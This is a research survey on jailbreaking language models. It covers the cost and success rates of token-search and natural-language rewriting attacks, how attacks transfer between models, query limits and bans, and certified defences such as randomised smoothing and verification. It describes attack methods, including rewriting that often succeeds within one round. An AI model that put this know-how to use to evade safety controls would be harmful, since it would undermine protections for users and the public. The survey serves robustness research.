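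A more encouraging result comes from *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), in which a language model wrote many attack prompts in parallel. The attacks succeeded on 14% of requests when OpenAI's GPT-5 used minimal reasoning and 23% when it used low reasoning, but on none when it used medium reasoning.

### Reuse, repetition and better optimisers

An attacker can run a search once and use the result many times. If a string found with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations works for 1,000 requests, the search averages 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per request, or less than a second on the processor assumed above.

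A string may also work on a model other than the one used to find it. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on one open model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. (They name two different source models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion.) The strings succeeded on 15% of requests. As the search on the source model continued, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off within the ten steps they allowed. Prompts written by people also transferred only partly. In the OpenAI study, prompts that had succeeded at one reasoning level succeeded at the others 19% to 36% of the time, depending on the level. An attacker with a large collection of old prompts can still try them all before starting a new search.

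An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating a plain request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. The model refused them all when it gave one reply per request, but when it gave 100, their judge model classified at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and checking 100 replies gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

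A developer who used a fixed power law to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to thousands would overestimate how well a system holds up against a persistent attacker. Earlier studies had found that the share of requests on which an attacker still fails falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proposes a model in which the exponent slowly grows, so that failures eventually fall faster than that. With its parameters fitted to 100 variations of each prompt, the model correctly predicted results for 10,000. Most of the paper's experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which requires access to the weights, but a smaller test with random character changes gave similar results.

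Better algorithms also reduce the computation a search needs on the same hardware. In *Claudini*, the best published optimiser got past a safety filter on 48% of test requests with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations each, and an optimiser designed by an AI agent reached 80% with the same budget. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist planted instructions, the best agent-designed optimisers raised the success rate from 82% to 100% with a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, or about 42 minutes on the same processor. The algorithms only had to be developed once, and the researchers have published them.

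Cheaper computation matters less than better algorithms here, because the attack is already cheap. Most attackers who would pay 30 cents for a run would also pay 60 cents.

### Attacks that need no token search

People were writing adversarial prompts in ordinary language before automatic token search existed, and language models can now write them too. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used this approach against three Anthropic models. The attacking model saw only the text of the replies, with no probabilities or gradients. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, using 7,826 harmful requests and counting only replies that at least four of five judge models considered harmful:

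| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in up to three rounds, keeping the best versions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

Most requests failed, and the fixed disguises hardly ever worked, unlike on the small open models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. Developers can evidently block some attacks that take little searching. But when the rewriting attack succeeded, it often needed only one round. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of the 670 successes that Franco traced came in the first round. Franco used a stronger attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so the comparison between them is uncertain.

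These attacks need no search over individual tokens, so the number of possible strings doesn't affect how much computation they need. Using more tokens doesn't always make them much more successful. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that some attacks succeeded nearly as often as the most successful ones while using far fewer tokens.

Nasr and colleagues similarly found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the recent defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

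An attack is also less useful if its disguise makes the model's answer worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this effect for 28 attacks on Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible. The loss is smallest in the most capable models, which would give attackers the most help.

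### What closed access adds

The effort of searching matters more when the attacker has to go through a company's interface. An attacker without the weights or probabilities can't compute gradients or measure the target loss directly, and the company can count and inspect the attempts.

Limits on queries can make a search slow even when it needs very little computation. Rando and Vaiter's random search needed an average of 18,000 evaluations on the easiest of their four models. At 100 messages a day, one account would need 180 days to run that many, even if the interface returned the loss.

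Monitoring and account bans have a similar effect. Suppose a company detects one attempt in ten and closes an account after the third detection, so an account lasts about 30 attempts. An attack that works once in 100 attempts then uses up three or four accounts on average, while one that works once in 10,000 uses up more than 300. If the company also makes new accounts hard to open, the second attack may not be worth the trouble, although sending 10,000 messages would otherwise be cheap. A modestly difficult search can therefore deter attackers when each failure carries a risk.

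The same controls do less against attacks that succeed quickly. Many of Franco's attacks succeeded in the first round, before a ban for repeated attempts would have taken effect. Franco attacked the models without the separate filters and monitoring that a company might use, and notes that these would reduce the success rate. But Zhu and colleagues report an attack that evades deployed filters almost perfectly, with almost no loss in answer quality.

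Most of this protection comes from the service's secrecy and its limits on use, rather than from text being discrete. If a service accepted vectors instead of tokens but kept its weights and probabilities secret, attackers still couldn't compute gradients on its model, and query limits and bans would still apply. In the opposite case, when attackers have the weights but must use tokens, a standard search takes minutes and nobody can limit or monitor it. They can also retrain the model, as Jain and colleagues pointed out, and skip the search.

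Discreteness does add some protection, because it prevents customers from sending soft prompts, which succeeded almost every time in the OpenAI study when their vectors were unrestricted. It may also make attacks transfer less well between models. McDonald and colleagues cite a test in which images designed to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. The GCG strings in *Risk Under Pressure* transferred to Qwen3 8B only 15% of the time. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, and the image test counted any wrong label as a success, including ordinary mistakes. Still, the results are consistent with closed weights protecting text better than images.

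The discreteness of tokens can protect a model only by making token search take more computation. A person or a language model that writes a persuasive request in plain English is already using valid tokens and doesn't need that search, so only the target model's training and the company's controls can stop the request.

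## Proving limits on what any prompt can do

If an attack breaks a model on 20 of 50 harmful requests, the model is robust on at most 60% of them. It may be robust on none, because a better attack might break the model on the other 30. So attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness. A defender who wants a lower bound has to prove something about every prompt an attacker could send, including prompts that no search has found.

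### Defences that hide the gradient

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading the upper bound can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which had seemed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial images in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

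One of the broken defences made images discrete, like text. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale became six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors attacked it by searching over these discrete inputs, and the model kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors had also reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. PEZ uses a similar approximation on tokens, with much less success.

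Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors dismissed an attack that covered many of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random choices, which cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences pass the test even though they obfuscate gradients.

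Athalye and colleagues reject the idea that slowing an attack down makes a model more robust. They regard two models as equally robust even if an attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other. That is right if the question is whether an adversarial input exists. A company that limits queries also has reason to care how much effort an attack takes, although a nine-second difference is too small to matter.

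### A stronger search against defended chatbots

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, carried out a similar exercise on language models. They tested seven defences on three open chat models, using 50 harmful requests and letting the attacker append 20 tokens to each. Four of the defences are deterministic. The other three change the text at random before the model reads it. Two of those replace or mask random tokens and then have another model repair the text. The third, SmoothLLM, alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's replies, as its co-inventor Alexander Robey explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The table gives the percentage of requests that each system still refused:

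| Defence | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reminder to behave safely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised safety prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random token replacement | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random masking | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| SmoothLLM | 62 | 68 | 64 |

The attack swaps one token at a time and uses no gradients. Tests on Llama 3 with the text filter showed that much of its success depends on careful engineering. The search succeeded on 88% of the requests within 100 steps and on 99.3% within 500. The success rate fell to 8% when the researchers ran the 100-step search against the model alone and added the filter only at the end. The rate was 9.3% when they didn't make sure that the system would split the finished text into the same tokens as during the search. Choosing candidates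 by gradient lowered it to 42.7%, although the three runs ranged from 4% to 82%.

The same filter had blocked every one of these attacks on Llama 3 when the attacker optimised against the undefended model. Its measured robustness was therefore either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the attacker knew about it. (The test counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may be useless to an attacker.)

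Chen and colleagues don't believe the high figures for the randomised defences. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, so the true robustness should be low, and that the noise mainly keeps the search from detecting progress. Their search didn't converge on these defences even in 1,000 steps. Their example is a harmful request followed by an instruction not to answer it, which a detector behind the masking defence labels as safe. But the label is arguably correct, and such a prompt wouldn't get an attacker a harmful reply. The history of image defences makes their explanation plausible, but their search didn't find the attacks that would confirm it.

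### A certificate from random changes

Randomness makes failed attacks hard to interpret, but it also makes proofs possible through a technique called randomised smoothing. For images, the technique adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages the classifier's answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise makes no sense for discrete tokens, and removes random parts of the text instead.

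Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, which is easier than certifying a whole chatbot. Let f(z) be the detector's score for a text z, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector changes the prompt x at random, scores the resulting version z, and averages over all versions:

g(x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · f(z)

The system flags a prompt x if g(x) is at least some threshold τ. Suppose a harmful prompt x has a score of g(x) = p_A before an attacker replaces d of its tokens to get x′. The defender wants to prove that g(x′) is still at least τ.

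Finding the lowest g(x′) directly would require a search over every x′, through a detector with billions of weights. The certificate instead ignores everything about the detector except its clean score, and asks how badly any function with that score could do:

minimise Σ_z p(z | x′) · f(z), subject to Σ_z p(z | x) · f(z) = p_A and 0 ≤ f(z) ≤ 1

The real detector is one of the functions this problem allows, so its score on x′ can't be below the minimum. For random replacement and masking, the minimum depends on how many tokens the attacker changed, not which ones, so one calculation covers every x′ with that number of changes.

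This is a linear program, specifically a fractional knapsack problem. Each version z is an item that adds clean mass p(z | x) towards the required total p_A and adversarial mass p(z | x′) to the sum being minimized. The solution takes the items with the least adversarial mass per unit of clean mass first, and only as much of the last one as is needed to reach p_A.

Suppose there are two versions that the clean prompt can produce:

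| Version | Clean mass | Adversarial mass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The other 0.4 of the adversarial mass is on versions that the clean prompt never produces, and the worst function gives those a score of 0. If the clean score is 0.7, the greedy method first takes all of the first version, which adds nothing to the score after the attack. The remaining 0.2 of the clean score comes from 40% of the second version's clean mass, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Every detector with a clean score of 0.7 therefore scores at least 0.24 after the attack.

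A detector that outputs only yes or no can't give the second version a score of 0.4. The problem is then a 0-1 knapsack, in which the defender must take each version whole or not at all, and the chosen versions need a total clean mass of at least 0.7. Reaching 0.7 takes both versions, so the bound rises to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only this second bound certifies the prompt.

The difference of 0.36 is an integrality gap. The greedy method splits at most one version, so the gap is always smaller than that version's adversarial mass and matters little when no single version is likely. Solving the 0-1 problem exactly can take exponential time because a prompt has exponentially many versions. Chen and colleagues use the fractional method in all their experiments. It stays fast because versions with the same cost ratio can be treated as a single item.

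### Hiding tokens at random

Masking gives the simplest formula. The defender hides each token independently with probability β, so all d replaced tokens are hidden with probability β^d. When that happens, the clean prompt x and the attacked prompt x′ look identical to the detector. If any of the d positions is visible, the masked prompt shows whether it came from x or x′.

In the worst case, the detector relies as much as possible on versions in which one of the original tokens at those positions is visible. These have a total clean mass of 1 − β^d, and the attacked prompt never produces them. Only the rest of the clean score is sure to survive:

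g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

If p_A = 0.95, β = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the bound is 0.95 − (1 − 0.59) = 0.54 for five replaced tokens and 0.95 − (1 − 0.53) = 0.48 for six. The certificate therefore covers any five replacements.

These numbers are optimistic for the defender, because the detector has to recognise harmful requests from only a tenth of their tokens. A sensible detector also labels a completely hidden prompt harmless. A prompt of N tokens is completely hidden with probability 0.9ᴺ, so a clean score of 0.95 is possible only for prompts of at least 29 tokens. Hiding fewer tokens makes detection easier but quickly weakens the guarantee. With β = 0.1, even a perfect clean score guarantees a score of only 0.01 after two replacements and 0.001 after three.

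For the same clean score, random replacement gives a certificate at least as strong as masking does, as long as β isn't extremely close to 1. This is because one can turn masked text into randomly replaced text without knowing the original, so replacement gives the worst-case function no extra information about which prompt the text came from. With a large vocabulary, the two certificates are nearly the same.

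### How far the certificates reach

Chen and colleagues made detectors by instructing ordinary language models to label requests as safe or unsafe. The certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without escaping detection. They report averages over the same 50 requests for two settings:

- **Changes anywhere.** The defence replaces every token at random with probability 0.1. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector, the average radius is 2.02 tokens.
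- **Changes after a fixed opening.** The first ten tokens of the request stay as they are. The defence appends 20 copies of a padding string and randomly replaces tokens in everything after the opening, with probability 0.25. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, the average radius is 6.41 tokens.

The second figure counts replacements within the padded region, so it doesn't mean that an attacker can append six arbitrary tokens without effect. The figure is higher partly because an attacker can't change the opening, which may contain most of the harmful meaning in a short request. If the defence completely randomises everything else, the radius becomes infinite, because the detector's output then depends only on the opening.

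Both results depend on an extremely low threshold of 0.000046. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one random version in 22,000 looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose this value because none of the 100,000 random versions they made of each harmless calibration prompt had triggered the detector. Higher thresholds soon eliminate the guarantee, as the average radius for changes anywhere shows:

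| Threshold | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Using such a low threshold would take a lot of computation. A service would have to run the detector on about 100,000 versions of a prompt scoring exactly at the threshold to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one that looks harmful. The certificates, each of which holds with 99% confidence, used a million versions per request, and the full set took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Fewer sampled versions may be enough. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that its certificates for models that read images are only slightly weaker with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples. In Chen and colleagues' data, a hundredfold reduction lowers the average radius for masking only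 from 1.64 to 1.39.

A better detector would hardly help in the second setting, where masking already certified an average of 6.57 tokens and can never certify more than seven. With β = 0.25, a perfect clean score guarantees a score of at least 0.25⁷ = 0.00006 after seven replacements, just above the threshold, but only 0.25⁸ = 0.000015 after eight, which is below it. In the first setting, the limit is four tokens.

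The meaning of the requests sets another limit. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens one must remove from each request before it stops being harmful. By their estimate, an ideal judge could keep its verdict through at most 2.12 token changes on average, so a radius of 2.02 is close to the most one should want for requests this short. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, because changing two well-chosen tokens can make a harmful request harmless, and a paraphrase can replace every word without making the request any less harmful.

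Real attacks go far beyond these radii. The search in the same study appended 20 tokens, and Rando and Vaiter's attack controlled all 100 tokens of the message. A prompt written from scratch is covered only if it is within about two replacements of a prompt that the detector already flags with high confidence. The certificates also don't cover insertions or deletions. Vicuna refused a long attack made of written examples 66% of the time with no defence, but only 16% with random replacement and 30% with masking, so the randomised defences made this attack more successful.

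If attackers can only append text, deleting tokens gives a stronger guarantee. Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined versions of a prompt with some tokens deleted and flagged the prompt if any version looked harmful. If they delete enough tokens, one version is the original request, so the attacker's added text can't hide it. The method can also flag a harmless prompt, since the prompt may contain a passage that looks harmful by itself.

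*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and presents one that needs only black-box access to the model.

### Why relaxation suits a defender

An attacker who solves a relaxed problem still has to round the solution to real tokens, but a defender can skip this step because a proof about all mixtures of tokens, or all vectors within some region, also covers every real prompt among them. A loose relaxation makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but the guarantee within that radius is still valid.

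The smoothing certificate relaxes the detector rather than the prompt, replacing the one real detector with all functions that have the same clean score, including ones that no training would produce. Chen and colleagues show that no method can prove more from the clean score alone. They suggest adding the detector's scores on several other reference prompts as constraints. The problem would still be a linear program, but the simple greedy method might no longer solve it.

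LP methods can prove a bound on what any prompt can do, but gradient descent on a non-convex problem can't. This limitation affects the most common way of using relaxation in defence.

### Training on soft prompts

Each step of adversarial training needs new attacks, so a token search that takes minutes per prompt is too slow. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) by attacking the embeddings directly. Training then has two nested parts:

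minimise over the weights θ: the average over requests of max L(θ, e + δ), where the maximum is over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here e is the embeddings of a request, and δ is the attacker's change to them. L is the training loss, which is high when the model complies with a harmful request (unlike the target loss, which is then low). A few gradient steps on δ produce an attack, and the model is then trained to refuse despite it.

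Later work has mostly kept this design. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest adversarial examples and leaves the attack on the embeddings unchanged. It also describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real-token attacks while using a similar amount of compute. Other researchers perturb vectors in the model's middle layers, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

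Some theory explains why training on vectors should help against text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified transformer with linear attention. It proves an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its real inputs, and the bound falls as the radius ε used in training grows. The analysis also suggests that embedding matrices work best when they don't stretch some directions much more than others, so the paper adds a penalty for uneven stretching. Fu and colleagues (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that training on short adversarial suffixes can protect against longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. Ignoring constant factors, training on suffixes of 20 tokens would help against suffixes of 400.

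None of this certifies a trained model, because gradient steps find only a local maximum and the model never trains on the stronger attacks they miss. Castillo and colleagues found that on Qwen, ordinary text removed more of the steering than freely optimised vectors did, which shows how much such a search can miss.

If the radius ε is smaller than the distance between neighbouring tokens, no token swap lies within it, so even an exact solution of the inner problem would prove nothing about real prompts. A much larger ε would include the swaps but also many vectors that no text produces, and a model that had to resist all of them might become less useful.

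Adversarial training may work even without a proof. Athalye and colleagues found that it was one of the two defences in their study that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and they couldn't reduce its reported robustness.

### Verifying the network itself

A defender can also try to track a set of inputs through the network and prove that none of them leads to a bad output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, distinguish two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and its running time can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier uses a relaxation and runs in polynomial time. It never certifies a false claim, but it may return "unknown".

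They give a small example of where the looseness comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that stores only the two ranges gives a looser bound of −4 to 4. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain ranges for some of the intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

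Better relaxations carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which solves this example exactly. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that the existing LP-based verifiers all belonged to one family, and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that family allows. On image classifiers, even these bounds closed little of the gap between what attacks could break and what verifiers could prove, so a faster solver for the same relaxations would not have been enough. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past this limit with a tighter relaxation of each neuron.

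Attention makes transformers harder to verify, because a verifier often knows only a range for each position's score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that, when the positions are sorted by value, the worst case sets the scores on one side of a cut-off to the top of their ranges and the rest to the bottom. With K positions, a verifier has only K + 1 cut-offs to check. On a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this method raised the share of images certified at one noise level from 46.5% to 92.5%.

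The guarantee weakens as inputs get longer. In tests on artificial attention problems, the new method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the score ranges. Separate ranges for the score and the value allow the worst case to combine a token's highest score with its most harmful value, even if no single input has both. Ataei's relaxation is tighter because it tracks the two together. Ataei also notes that nobody can tell a weak certificate from a fragile model without a guarantee on how loose the bound is.

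These methods are far from certifying a chatbot. The experiments with the new attention bound use small image models, and Ataei's tests on GPT-2 small certify individual attention heads or other parts of the network, not its replies. Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools must fit the weights and the matrices of bounds on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

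*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates robustness in the embedding space and offers probabilities instead of proofs. An estimate of how often random changes cause a failure is useful for assessing the risk of accidents, but it is little help in assessing the risk from an attacker who searches for failures, because a rare failure can still be easy to find.

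### Bounding one reply over all prompts

The certificates so far cover only inputs near some starting point. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims for a guarantee that holds for every prompt. The goal is to find a number ε_y for each possible reply y such that no prompt makes the model produce y with probability above ε_y. This bound should be large for replies on the system's intended subject and tiny for all others.

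One can get such a bound by limiting how far the system may depart from a reference model that produces only suitable replies. Suppose the reference model never sees the prompt, and the system never makes a reply more than 10³⁰ times as likely as the reference model does. A useful reply with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ can then have any probability up to 1, but a harmful reply with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ can't have a probability above 10⁻³⁰. This limit is the same for every prompt, so the attacker's method of search makes no difference.

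The guarantee applies to each reply separately, but there are a great many ways to phrase a harmful one. Bounding the chance of getting any of them requires adding up their individual bounds. In the example, the sum is below 1 only if the reference model gives all harmful replies together a probability below 10⁻³⁰. That may be possible for an assistant that only answers questions about tax returns. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because the reference model has to cover chemistry, medicine and computer security, where useful and harmful replies can be almost equally likely.
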